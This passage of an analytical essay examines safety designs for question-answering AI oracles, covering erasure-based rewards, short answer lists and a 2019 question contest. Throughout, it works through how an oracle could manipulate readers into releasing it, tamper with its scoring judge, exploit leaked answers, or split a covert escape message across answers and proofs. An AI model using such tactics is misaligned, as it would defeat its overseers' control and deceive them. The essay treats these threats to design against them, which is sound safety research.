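Let s(o) be the expected score of answer o when nobody reads it. The expected reward is P(E | o) · s(o), so an answer can do well by being accurate or by being likely to be erased. In the petrol example, s is 0.79 for the honest forecast of 30% and 0.54 for a forecast of 80%. Suppose a fault in the random draw makes the answer "80%" raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 2%. Its expected reward is then 0.02 × 0.54 = 0.0108, against 0.0079 for the honest answer. The oracle therefore announces 80%, and the town reads it 98 times in 100. When the town reads it, the shortage becomes as likely as forecast, which is the self-fulfilling prediction the design was meant to prevent.

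Much smaller faults also matter. A forecast of 38% is off by eight percentage points, which lowers its expected score by only 0.0064, to 0.7836. If giving that answer raises the chance of erasure from 1% to 1.01%, it earns slightly more on average than the honest forecast. By counting missing answers, the operators could detect a doubled erasure rate after about a thousand questions, but they would need about four million to notice a rise from 1% to 1.01%. Counting erasures is a useful check on the machinery, but it is no substitute for a generator that the answer cannot affect.

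An oracle gains from more erasures if its score is positive, as in 1 − (F − o)², and from fewer if its score is negative, as in −(F − o)². Under the negative score, an answer that prevented erasure would earn zero, more than any honest answer. The positive score seems the better choice because its failures are easier to notice. An oracle that caused extra erasures would leave its users with missing answers, whereas one that prevented all erasures would appear to work perfectly even though its answers were never scored.

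A designer might try to remove both incentives by paying a constant c in read episodes instead of zero:

R = I_E · S(F, o) + (1 − I_E) · c.

The expected reward is then

𝔼[R | o] = c + P(E | o) · (s(o) − c).

If c equals the honest answer's expected score, here 0.79, the honest answer earns 0.79 on average, whatever the chance of erasure. Every other answer earns less, unless it makes erasure impossible, in which case it also earns 0.79.

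| Answer | Chance of erasure | Reward with 1 − (F − o)² | Reward with −(F − o)² | Reward with 1 − (F − o)² and c = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0.0079 | −0.0021 | 0.790 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.0158 | −0.0042 | 0.790 |
| 80% | 2% | 0.0108 | −0.0092 | 0.785 |
| 80% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.790 |

However, the right constant depends on the question. To know that it is 0.79, the designer must already know that the chance of a shortage is 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for moving an agent from one reward to another has a similar requirement. They add to the agent's reward the difference between what it would have expected under the old reward and what it expects under the new one, so somebody has to know those expectations.

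Setting the constant from the oracle's own answer does not work, because the oracle can raise its reward by misreporting. An honest forecast o of a yes-or-no event has an expected score of 1 − o(1 − o). If a designer used that formula as the reward in read episodes, the oracle would announce 0%, earning 1 when people read the answer and 0.7 on average when they don't, for an overall average of 0.997.

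A rough guess from outside can still help if it is too low. Suppose the designer sets c at 0.78. The honest answer earns slightly more than 0.78, and any answer that scores below 0.78 on average earns at most 0.78. To beat the honest answer, a forecast must lie within ten percentage points of the truth, however strongly it affects the chance of erasure. If the designer guesses 0.80, the honest answer earns 0.7999 and any text that prevents erasure earns 0.80. So a constant can limit the damage from a faulty draw if the designer cautiously estimates how predictable the quantity is, but it cannot remove the incentives entirely.

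### Attacks on the automated judge

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that the oracle gains nothing from manipulation, provided it cannot manipulate the judge. The alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned this assumption in a comment under Wei Dai's post, pointing out that a physical system computes the score and the oracle's output can affect that system. He thought that making the judge very hard to attack would run into the same problems as confinement, because the engineers would still be running a system that searches for ways to hurt them.

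Wei Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the answer waits in a memory buffer with minimal processing and the judge only computes a simple distance from an independently produced true value. In the petrol forecast, the judge reads a whole number from 0 to 100, subtracts the true value and squares the result. A number like that leaves hardly any room for an attack, and engineers can check such a short program line by line.

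Longer answers are harder to defend against. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. The player can act on the machine only through moves in the game, just as the oracle can act only through its answer. A judge that interprets paragraphs of prose would be a far larger program than one that subtracts two numbers, so it would have more places for such a bug.

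An oracle could also tamper with the judge's data if its stored answer could corrupt the feed that reports F. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of tampering, which changes the information a reward program receives, from tampering with the program itself. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Making the feed one-way, from the source to the judge, keeps the stored answer from corrupting it directly.

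Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward process indefinitely as agents become more capable. They prefer designs in which tampering would not increase the reward. To check a design, they draw a diagram with arrows from each thing to the things it can affect. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward machinery to the reward, the agent cannot increase its reward by tampering. The erased episode has no such path as Armstrong and O'Rourke describe it. Turner's objection adds an arrow from the stored answer to the judge's computer, so tampering might increase the reward, though the diagram can't show whether it would.

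Another commenter replied to Turner that the usual training method would not reward attacks on the judge. Wei Dai then compared an oracle that minimises the true distance between its answer and the outcome with one that minimises whatever number the judge reports. The two behave identically in training unless there is an attack. Even the first could gain by breaking out and changing the outcome to match its answer. Wei Dai concluded that the training would have to produce an oracle that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't. This seemed to Wei Dai a rather unnatural kind of agent to aim for, and Wei Dai added a note about the change of mind to the post.

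In a discussion under *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant similarly asked how anybody could secure the judge and the containment against a superintelligence. Another replied that a contest then under way was partly about this, but said they had begun to doubt some of the ideas proposed there. Neither was sure what capabilities the design assumed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's power over its readers, but not about its power over the judge. If they assumed the worst about both, the design would fail by their own standard. Its main achievement is to replace a human reader, whom nobody knows how to make immune to persuasion, with a program that may be small enough to check completely. This is a large improvement for numerical forecasts and a much smaller one for long written answers.

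### Leaks of erased answers

An erased answer can also reach people by accident. Engineers keep logs and backups, and someone checking the oracle's performance may read the answer there. If this happens before the outcome is known, the answer can influence the outcome.

Whether leaks give the oracle a reason to answer dishonestly depends on how often they happen and how large its reward can be. Suppose a fraction λ of erased petrol forecasts becomes public. An answer of 80% then has an expected score of 0.84λ + 0.54(1 − λ), which exceeds the honest 0.79 only if more than five in six leak. But suppose another answer, useless as a forecast, would persuade any reader to release the oracle, which could then give itself a reward of 1,000. If one in a thousand erased answers leaked, that answer would have an expected reward of 1, again more than 0.79. If the judge cannot record a reward above 1,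 the same answer beats the honest forecast only if about four in five erased answers leak. A firm cap on the reward is therefore an easy way to protect against rare leaks and rare successful attacks on the judge, provided that the attack cannot also remove the cap.

The operators can also cause a leak by asking again. When they receive no answer, they will naturally want to put the same question to another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events of the two oracles. The operators want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle reports 𝔼(F | E₁), and because it predicts the second question, its answer mostly describes a world where people have read the second oracle's forecast. Other organisations' oracles, which have their own erasure draws, can have a similar effect.

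### Rare events that stand in for a human choice

Another indifference method for events that an agent might manipulate is the *policy counterfactual*, which replaces the event with what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For an oracle, the default could be silence, and the score would compare the forecast with the profit the company would have made if the oracle had said nothing. Nobody can observe that profit once people have read the forecast, so a program would have to estimate it from a model of the world. Random erasure actually silences the oracle in a few episodes, so the judge can measure the profit.

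The *causal counterfactual* also uses rare random events, but lets a person's actual decision control the agent. Suppose a person can press a button that changes the agent's reward from R₀ to R₁. An agent that expects to earn more under R₁ would try to get the button pressed, and one that expects to earn less would try to prevent it. The designer therefore adds two rare events that the agent cannot influence. Y₁ forces the button down and Y₀ jams it in the up position. The reward is

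R = I_{Y₀} · R₀ + I_{Y₁} · R₁,

so the agent earns nothing in the usual case where the person decides, and gains nothing by persuading or obstructing that person. Suppose the person then presses the button. The agent sees that it is down, which rules out Y₀. The only remaining way to earn a reward is for Y₁ to have pushed the button, so the agent works towards R₁, as the person wanted.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this under three conditions. First, the probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability of a press that the agent could bring about, and the probability of Y₀ must never exceed the lowest probability of no press that it could bring about. Second, Y₁ and Y₀ must each be independent of the reward attached to them. Third, the agent must never become certain that neither event has happened, because it would then have no reward left to pursue.

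The last condition makes the button harder to build than the oracle, because the agent with the button must be unable to tell a person's press from a forced one for as long as it keeps acting. An oracle must be kept from learning the draw only until it has answered.

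## When to use a short list of permitted answers instead

For some questions, people can list every useful answer before they ask. Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper also proposed a design for these questions, the low-bandwidth oracle, which needs no random erasure. The oracle picks one answer from a short list, people read it and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next.

This oracle gains by influencing its readers. If its reward depends on how far the stock it names rises, and people buy that stock, their purchases raise its reward. The design relies instead on limiting what the oracle can say. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's decision problem, an oracle that can write anything will find e, the output that leads to its release. An oracle limited to 32 company names can output e only if e is one of those names.

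### Writing the list and the reward

The operators write the list, L, before they ask the question, so the oracle contributes no wording. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits of information, and each further bit doubles the length of the list. With 32 entries, someone can consider what would happen if the oracle picked each one. A choice among a million research projects carries only about 20 bits, far fewer than a page of prose, but nobody could check that many entries.

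In an earlier post, *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, Armstrong has an oracle pick which of 1,000 stocks will grow most in the coming year. At the end of the year, the operators type in that stock's rank, and the oracle's only goal is to make the number small. Armstrong calls this goal very unsafe in itself, because an oracle that broke out or manipulated its operators could make the number as small as it liked. He therefore rules out clarifying questions and every other channel except the answer, and he warns that the oracle will choose any listed answer that would let it take over.

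The 2017 paper turns the rank into a reward between 0 and 1. Let |L| be the number of stocks on the list and r(o) the final rank of the stock o that the oracle named, with 1 the best. Then

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five stocks, the rewards for first to last place are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Suppose stock A will finish first with probability 0.6 and last with probability 0.4, while stock B will certainly finish second. Naming A has an expected reward of 0.6 and naming B has 0.75, so the oracle names B. This formula favours a good average rank over the best chance of winning. A designer who wants the most likely winner should give a reward of 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

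### Ending the reward with the episode

A five-bit limit on each answer does little to constrain an oracle that cares about its rewards in later episodes. In twenty episodes it could send 100 bits, perhaps by choosing slightly worse stocks to spell out a message. The operators must therefore settle the reward by a fixed date and then reset the oracle. Armstrong's earlier post adds that the oracle must not share a lasting goal with other copies of itself.

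*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives some theoretical support for short episodes. It models a person who follows a certain share of an adviser's suggestions, and the adviser's messages can raise that share. The adviser earns a reward for approval in each round. Building up the person's reliance increases its total reward only if enough rounds remain. In one worked example, the best-scoring adviser never does so in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The threshold of sixteen is specific to that example, and Oberman's adviser has a much wider choice of messages than a short list allows, but the incentive to build later influence does not depend on long messages. Oberman also proves that resetting the relationship often enough removes this incentive.

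If the oracle cares only a little about later episodes, Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend a shorter list and questions with one clear best answer, so that the oracle would lose too much reward by sending a code. Under the stock formula, naming the runner-up reduces the oracle's reward by 1/999, or about 0.001, when the list has 1,000 stocks, and by a third when it has four.

### Answers that survive being read

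People read the answer before the outcome is known, so a useful question needs an answer that is still good after they react. Armstrong and O'Rorke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best if nobody read it is still the best when people read it.

A short list of permitted answers usually works for a question like "Which of these stocks will rise most?" If people learn the name of the fastest-growing stock, they buy it, and it rises further. The list fails if a city asks which of three bridges will have the most accidents next year and repairs the one the oracle names. Suppose the bridges will have 30, 20 and 10 accidents if nobody reads the answer, and a repair prevents nine accidents in ten. Whichever bridge the oracle names will then have the fewest accidents, so every answer earns 0 and the oracle has no reason to name the most dangerous bridge. A counterfactual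 oracle would forecast 30, 20 and 10, because it predicts a year in which the city received no warning.

An oracle can answer some questions about preventable harm if the designer bases its reward on something other than the harm itself. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles. Wei Dai's entry on predicting crime rewards the oracle for the seriousness of the crime that a search uncovers, so police can act on the answer without invalidating it. The entry shared the low-bandwidth prize, which Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in 2020.

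A question can also be useful even if it doesn't strictly have the property. In his earlier post, Armstrong accepts that the oracle might find only a top-ten stock because the operators react to its answer, when it could have found the best one if nobody had acted on the answer. Asking is still worthwhile unless the reaction removes all of the advantage.

However, a question can have top answer preservation and still get a harmful answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors then lose confidence, and the company fails. Suppose an oracle must name one of twenty companies and earns 1 if that company fails. The weakest would fail with probability 0.3 if nobody read the answer and 0.9 if the oracle named it. For a healthy company that lives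 on short-term credit, the probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.95. The weakest company is still the likeliest to fail after the oracle names it, so the question has top answer preservation. Yet the oracle earns more on average by naming the healthy company, which would probably ruin it. The short list limits the damage to one of the twenty companies, but even that may be more than the operators should accept.

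### Scoring a question that has no objective outcome

Stock prices supply a ranking, but no market ranks research teams by how much good they would do with a grant, so ranking them properly would mean funding every team on the list. The example in the *Contest* post avoids this by funding only two teams for a year, the one the oracle names and one the operators draw at random from the rest of the list. The operators then judge which team did better and reward the oracle if it was the one it named.

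This gives the oracle the same incentive as the stock formula. Suppose A would rank r-th if the operators funded and judged every team. It would then do better than |L| − r of the other |L| − 1 teams, so the chance that it beats a randomly drawn one is

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1).

With five teams, the second-best team beats a randomly chosen rival with probability 0.75, which equals the reward for second place in the stock example. The operators need to fund only two teams instead of five.

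The judges are the weak point, because if they know which team the oracle chose, they may favour it or be harder on it, and the oracle will take this into account. In one contest entry, the oracle would find the most overlooked comment on a forum, and judges would score it alongside random comments without knowing which one the oracle had picked. Another contestant proposed that the oracle rank a million experiments by how much practical knowledge they would yield. A program would draw three at random, people would carry them out, and experts would rank the results before anybody learned the oracle's ranking. The oracle would earn a positive score only if the experts' ranking agreed with its own.

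This second scheme protects the judges well, but it also releases the names of the oracle's top ten experiments. Ten names from a million carry about 177 bits, even in random order, so the design is not low-bandwidth. Hiding the choice also doesn't stop an oracle from picking whatever will impress judges most. A commenter raised this problem with an entry that asked which paragraph of a research proposal deserved more study, noting that the reward favours apparent insight over real insight.

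### Two short answers can make a long one

Armstrong and O'Rorke describe escape in cryptographic terms. An eavesdropper, Eve, would release the oracle if she learned a secret key, so the oracle tries to pass it to her through its answers. She must be almost certain of the key, because a poor guess is no use to her.

Suppose the key has ten bits, and so 1,024 possible values. An oracle with a list of 32 answers can narrow it down to 32 possibilities, which leaves Eve with a 3% chance of guessing correctly. Two such oracles can give 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined answers, enough to identify the key exactly. Operators who check each of the 32 answers on both lists make 64 checks but leave the 1,024 pairs unexamined. One answer might recommend hiring a particular contractor and the other giving contractors access to a particular building, and each could be harmless on its own but harmful in combination.

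The operators can prevent this by verifying the first answer and settling its reward before they ask the second question. The first oracle then gains nothing from a message that the second one completes. If the operators ask both at once, or ask the second while the first is waiting for its outcome, releasing the oracles can raise both rewards. Safely asking two oracles about stock prices a year ahead therefore takes two years. Counterfactual oracles have a similar problem, because one oracle's answer can lead its readers to release both while the other's answer is erased and has yet to be rewarded.

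### Choosing between the two designs

| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | The answer cannot affect the random draw, the judge or, while hidden, the outcome | Every listed answer is safe to act on |
| Length of an answer | As long as the judge can score securely | A few bits |
| World the answer describes | One in which nobody reads it | One in which people read it and act on it |
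| How often it must be scored | Only in erased episodes, say 1 in 100 | In every episode |
| Typical failures | A forecast that reading makes wrong, a leak, an attack on the judge | A dangerous entry on the list, a harmful self-fulfilling answer, a message split between oracles |

Both designs also require the oracle to care only about the current episode.

The low-bandwidth oracle suits choices such as which of a dozen proposals to fund. The funder wants to know how each proposal will turn out if funded, and the oracle's reward depends on that outcome. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a forecast made as if nobody will read it "describes the wrong world", because anyone who has read the answer cannot be in a world where they never learn it.

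But when people will read the answer, more than one answer can be correct, and the oracle can choose among them, as with the bank-run forecasts of 10% and 90%. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the reply, and either figure would come true. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities calculated by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. The counterfactual oracle also avoids the choice, since only one figure is correct when nobody reads the answer.

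The counterfactual oracle is better for long answers and for warnings. The bridge example shows why it suits warnings, and no list of 32 entries could include a useful essay or a mathematical proof. The counterfactual oracle also needs far less judging. Every time people consult a low-bandwidth oracle about grants, someone must fund a second team and a panel must give a verdict.

The low-bandwidth oracle is also more vulnerable to other actors who can reward it. The commenter cousin_it imagined asking one for the best course of action when a hostile AI was about to emerge. If one of the listed actions would stop the hostile AI, the oracle would recommend a different one, so that the hostile AI would win and give the oracle the maximum reward. Every action on the list could look sensible to the people who wrote it, so checking the entries one at a time would not reveal the danger.

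### Combining the designs

The contestant sandfort suggested a way to turn any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. The oracle picks an answer o from the list L as before. If the erasure event E occurs, people never see o. Instead, a program draws an answer l at random from L, and people act on l and score the result as R(l). The oracle receives R(l) if o and l are the same answer.

In sandfort's formula, an oracle whose answer differs from l receives minus infinity. This cannot work as written. Any answer on a list of two or more has some chance of missing, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle has no reason to prefer one to another. If a miss earns zero instead, the expected reward for answer o is

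ε · R(o) / |L|,

which ranks the answers exactly as R does.

The main advantage of a counterfactual oracle is that people rarely have to score its answers. With ε at 1%, a grant-making body would need a test year and a panel for only one question in a hundred. Sandfort also proposed asking a series of these oracles for advice, for example on designing a processor, and stopping at the first erasure to build and test what the advice so far recommends. Ten oracles with five bits each would supply 50 bits, and all ten answers would arrive in about 90% of runs. Sandfort considered this much safer than a single answer of the same length. That is right if each oracle cares only about its own reward. An oracle can be rewarded only when the series stops at its own answer, so it gains nothing by starting a message that later answers must complete. The operators can also ask the next question without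 waiting for an outcome.

The combination does not make an individual answer any safer, as sandfort acknowledged. In an erased episode people still read and act on l, and the oracle is rewarded when l matches its own choice. If e is on the list, R(e) is the highest reward available, so the oracle picks e. The list therefore needs the same careful checking as before.

Sandfort's version also wastes most of its scores. With 32 answers and ε at 1%, the oracle's answer matches a tested one only once in 3,200 episodes on average, which gives it very little feedback to learn from. A random audit would save as much work without erasing anything. People would read every answer, and a random draw would decide whether to score it and end the series. The expected reward would be ε · R(o), and the oracle would receive 32 times as many scores. Sandfort's version does have one advantage over the audit.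 If people know that the tested answer l was drawn at random, the oracle's reputation cannot help its choice succeed.

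## Choosing questions a counterfactual oracle can answer

A counterfactual oracle can answer at any length, but it earns a reward only when a program can score an answer that nobody has read. The person asking has to decide in advance how the program will score the answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) treats the question and the quantity F as the same thing, so a person asks a question by defining F.

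### What the question must specify

The definition of F must be unambiguous, because a program will apply it. "Will Congress do a good job?" is too vague. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, which asks for questions about 2026 that forecasters could answer, suggests asking instead whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December. Naming the polling firm would complete the definition. When someone entered "What is good?" in Armstrong's 2019 contest for oracle questions, another reader replied that the AI would need a way to find out how well it had done.

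A precise question can still miss what the asker wanted to know. One contestant, a former forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They signed one, but it broke down two days later. Most forecasters had given the signing a low probability because they expected no lasting peace, so they were wrong. A more accurate oracle would have forecast the signing and misled anyone who wanted to know whether peace would last. A looser question, such as whether the asker will consider a country "safe", has a different problem, because the oracle then forecasts the asker's opinion rather than the country's safety.

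The outcome must also be known before the episode ends. One contestant asked what view they would reach on a problem after a decade of thought, which would take ten years to score. Another asked for the most likely reason nobody has found signs of alien life, but there is no foreseeable date when the answer will be available. After reading the first entries, Armstrong added a rule that each entry must state how long the episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome by its end.

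The judge must be able to measure the outcome without help. In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) reminded contestants that every question must include an automated way to check the answer, and complained that some clearly hadn't understood how the oracles worked. A person could type in the outcome instead, but Armstrong thought this would take great discipline, since that person must report it dispassionately without knowing the forecast.

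The measurement must also test how well the answer matches the world, not what the answer achieves. One entry asked a counterfactual oracle to draft a nuclear arms agreement and rewarded it according to the number of countries that signed. But no country can sign a draft that nobody has read, so every draft earns the same reward in an erased episode. The designer could fix the question by having diplomats write an agreement after an erasure and rewarding the oracle for predicting their text. The oracle would then give the agreement the diplomats would have reached, which may be no better than the ones they usually reach.

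Finally, the people asking have to decide what they will do if they get no answer, because the oracle forecasts a world where they follow that plan. Armstrong regards this as crucial, and in his design they wait until the judge has scored the hidden answer before asking again.

### Trying the treatment after an erasure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new drug will cure a patient. It defines F as 1 if the patient recovers within thirty days and 0 otherwise. The chance of recovery is 70% with the drug and 40% with the usual treatment, and the doctors plan to use the drug only if the oracle's forecast is good. When E occurs, they have no forecast and give the usual treatment, so the oracle answers 40% no matter how well the drug works. Redefining F as recovery after taking the drug doesn't help, because no patient takes it in an erased episode and the judge has nothing to score.

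The answer becomes useful if the doctors commit to giving the drug whenever E occurs. The oracle then answers 70%. With an erasure chance of 1%, about one patient in a hundred will receive the drug without a forecast, much as in a clinical trial. The hospital must accept this before it asks.

Existing records can sometimes replace the trial. One contestant imagined 100 mice that had received various cancer treatments five years earlier. The oracle would write a program that estimates how long a mouse will live from a description of the mouse, its cancer and its treatment. After an erasure, the judge would run the program on the 100 recorded cases and reward accuracy and also brevity, to stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. The episode lasts only as long as the program takes to run, but this method works only for treatments that somebody has already tried.

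### Deciding at random between options

To compare the drug with the usual treatment, the hospital can ask for two forecasts, o_D and o_U, and commit to tossing a coin after an erasure. The judge scores only the forecast for the treatment the patient received:

R = I_E · [I_D · S(F, o_D) + I_U · S(F, o_U)],

where I_D is 1 if the patient gets the drug and I_U is 1 if the patient gets the usual treatment. The coin toss is independent of everything else, so the best answers are 𝔼(F | E, D) and 𝔼(F | E, U), which are 70% and 40%.

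The hospital cannot replace the coin with the doctors' judgement. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, which the doctors can see but the oracle cannot tell from the records. The drug raises a severely ill patient's chance of recovery from 10% to 50%, and a mildly ill patient's from 70% to 90%. If the doctors choose the treatment after an erasure and give the drug only to severely ill patients, the best-scoring forecasts are 50% recovery with the drug and 70% with the usual treatment. The hospital would then reject a drug that helps both groups.

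Decision markets face the same difficulty. Traders bet on what will follow if, say, a company replaces its chief executive, and the organiser cancels the bets if the company keeps the current one. If the board acts only when it has bad news that the traders lack, the prices will reflect the bad news as well as the effect of the change. Some designs therefore have the company decide at random in a small share of cases. The bets that count in those cases are like the oracle's erased answers, because chance selects both.

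*Contest* applies random commitment to grants. The funder commits to drawing two teams at random if E occurs, funding both for a year and comparing their work. It then asks the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. If the oracle chose from a thousand teams, the draw would include its choice in only two of every thousand erased episodes, or one in 50,000 questions at an erasure chance of 1%.

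The oracle can instead give a forecast oᵢ for every team. Call the drawn teams A and B, and let W be 1 if the funder judges A's work better and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E · S(W, o_A).

Because the funder draws both teams at random, the best value of oᵢ is the probability that team i beats a randomly chosen rival. Every erased episode now provides a score for one forecast, and the funder supports the team with the highest forecast. The forecasts also can't bias the judges, since nobody has seen them.

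The oracle predicts what the funder will do after an erasure, which may differ from what the funder promised. If the funder would abandon the draw and support a favourite, the hospital's problem returns. The contestant who proposed ranking a million experiments suggested running the test experiments before switching the oracle on, in case it doubted that people would run them afterwards. The results would have to stay hidden from the oracle. Another commenter suggested buying insurance that pays out if E occurs. Two grants of £100,000 cost £200,000 after an erasure, but with a 1% chance of erasure the average cost is £2,000 a question, so the premium should be affordable.

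Random commitment doesn't work for actions that nobody would take even once. A government that wanted to ask what would happen if it shut down the national grid would have to be ready to shut it down in one episode out of a hundred. Random commitment also fails when there are too many options. One contestant proposed that after an erasure a program should generate a random text of n bits, check whether it answers the question, and reward the oracle if the text is correct and matches the oracle's answer. For 100 bits, about a dozen characters, the chance of a match is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The incentive is correct, but in practice the oracle would never receive the reward.

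### The 2019 contest and its winners

In *Contest*, Armstrong asked for questions that were safe and useful. He offered $350 for the best question for each of the two designs and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work, for a total of $1,000. Entries closed on 31 August 2019, and he published *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* on 17 June 2020.

| Prize | Winner | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | Several ways to forecast work that people would otherwise do themselves |
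| $350, low-bandwidth oracle | Wei Dai and William_S jointly | Finding crimes; criticising plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | The "bucket chain" flaw in oracles that forecast overlapping periods |
| $50 | evhub | Letting the people who answer after an erasure consult the oracle on sub-questions |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of evhub's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
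| $25 | romeostevensit | An outline of issues around oracles |

Armstrong gave Wei Dai first prize because he thought the best entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work, and Wei Dai's were the most useful of these. Before the contest closed, Wei Dai had suggested reserving some of the money for good criticism, and Armstrong liked the idea. People who had found flaws received $200 of the discretionary $300.

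In Wei Dai's low-bandwidth crime entry, the oracle names a map location and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Police search it and look further only if they find enough evidence. Wei Dai described this as a way to run a minimally intrusive police state. The oracle has many more possible answers than the design's name suggests. If it can choose any ten-metre square of land on Earth and any of ten places to look there, each answer carries about 44 bits, and nobody could check every possible answer. The designers would therefore have to rely on a search being fairly harmless wherever it happens.

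William_S would give the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle would pick one, and the researchers would pick another at random. They would spend a fixed period on both and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Finding a fatal flaw would count as very useful. In a counterfactual version, the researchers would draw both lines at random, and only after an erasure.

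### Forecasting events

The simplest counterfactual entry used Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The oracle receives every question due to resolve before a set date and gives a probability for each. After an erasure, nobody sees the probabilities and the questions resolve as usual. The judge awards the oracle the points it would have earned on the site. Metaculus has already fixed the wording and deadlines, and nobody has to change their behaviour after an erasure. The contest thread contains no objection to this entry, though the peace treaty example applies to any question the site has worded badly.

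Wei Dai's entry "Pre-crime" asks a counterfactual oracle to predict future crimes so that police can prevent them. After an erasure, the police have no warning, the crimes happen, and a program compares the predictions with a database of recorded crime.

Wei Dai pointed out that this oracle cannot predict a crime that disables the oracle or its scoring system. Let J be the event that the judge survives to record a score. The reward is then I_E · I_J · S(F, o), and the best answer is 𝔼(F | E, J). Suppose a city has a 5% chance of a minor earthquake and a 1% chance of one that destroys the computer. The true chance of an earthquake is 6%, but the oracle will report about 5.1% because it excludes cases where the more serious earthquake happens.

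A commenter proposed rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack were certain to succeed, then correcting the reward later if the judge was still working. Wei Dai thought this might work if engineers could program the oracle to care directly about its reward. An oracle that learns from recorded scores would still learn never to forecast a successful attack, because such forecasts never earn a recorded reward. But it would forecast a failed attack when one was likely, and its operators could take that as a warning, as long as they remembered that the real attack might well succeed.

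### Forecasting work that people would have done

In most of Wei Dai's entries, people commit to doing some work themselves if E occurs, and the oracle predicts the result. In the 99 out of 100 episodes where E does not occur, they receive the prediction immediately and save the time. In one entry, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. Wei Dai argued that this is safe because it only shows researchers posts like those they would have written anyway. When a commenter asked whether another AI might have written some of the posts to manipulate people, Wei Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team.

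A broader entry, "Plagiarize the future", proposes having the oracle predict future articles from any newspaper, journal or blog. Readers could use them to prepare for disasters, advance a field of research or make money. After an erasure, the publication appears as normal and the judge compares its articles with the prediction. Wei Dai raised the main objection in the entry itself. As with the earthquake, the predicted articles will never report a disaster that destroys the judge, so readers may feel safer than they should.

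These oracles provide faster answers, but not more insightful ones. Someone in the thread asked whether an oracle could explain how important coffee is to the American economy. A commenter suggested having an expert write the best possible essay whenever the oracle's answer is erased unread, then scoring the oracle on how closely its own essay matches. The commenter added that this would give only human-level performance. Another contestant proposed having an oracle predict the votes of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who discuss a proposed law with experts over several months. The contestant thought this might be better suited to testing how well an AI understands human morality than to making laws.

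Mathematical proofs avoid the human limit because a program can check one in seconds without comparing it with an expert's version. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on whether people read it, so there is no need to ask what would have happened otherwise. Contestants worried that people might not understand the proofs and that the oracle might exploit bugs in the checker. One suggested using several checkers. A commenter noted that it is easy to hide messages in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. The counterfactual reward gives the oracle no reason to hide messages or to avoid hiding them, since every valid proof earns the same reward. Rewarding shorter proofs would discourage the unnecessary steps.

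In "Superintelligent Agents", another entry by Wei Dai, the oracle forecasts what a committee would recommend doing next, and a machine carries out the predicted recommendation. If E occurs, the committee meets and makes its own recommendation, which the judge compares with the forecast. Over a thousand decisions, the committee would meet about ten times, and the machine could act without waiting for it the rest of the time.

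The committee can also recommend asking the oracle about the consequences of an action X. After an erasure, someone performs X and the committee scores the result numerically. By asking about several actions and choosing among them, the system approximates a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better options in a set of ordinary ones instead of searching for the very best. As with the government and the power grid, the committee must propose only actions it is willing to see performed, because an erasure leads to the action being carried out.

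cousin_it's entry leaves the choice of subject until later. The users commit that, if the oracle stays silent, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they could have sent to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. cousin_it suggested that it might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The lottery numbers would be useless, since the oracle can only predict the message and a fair draw is unpredictable, but the message could still direct attention to something the users hadn't thought of asking about. cousin_it soon argued that hostile AI systems in the future could exploit such messages.

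sandfort proposed a version that chooses when to send the message. The oracle picks a time t and a message, and a machine delivers the message at t unless E occurs. In that case, the users enter the message they wish they had received at the end of the episode, along with the ideal time t*. The reward is −(t* − t)² if the messages match. The users don't learn about the erasure until the end, so events before t are the same in either case. With a single permitted message, such as "stop", this could tell a team when to end a research programme before it produces dangerous results, without losing the useful results that came earlier. The squared penalty is a poor choice for that purpose. If the programme is equally likely to become dangerous in week 30 or week 40, the best-scoring alert arrives in week 35, which is five weeks too late half the time. A designer who wants an early warning should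 penalise late alerts more than early ones.

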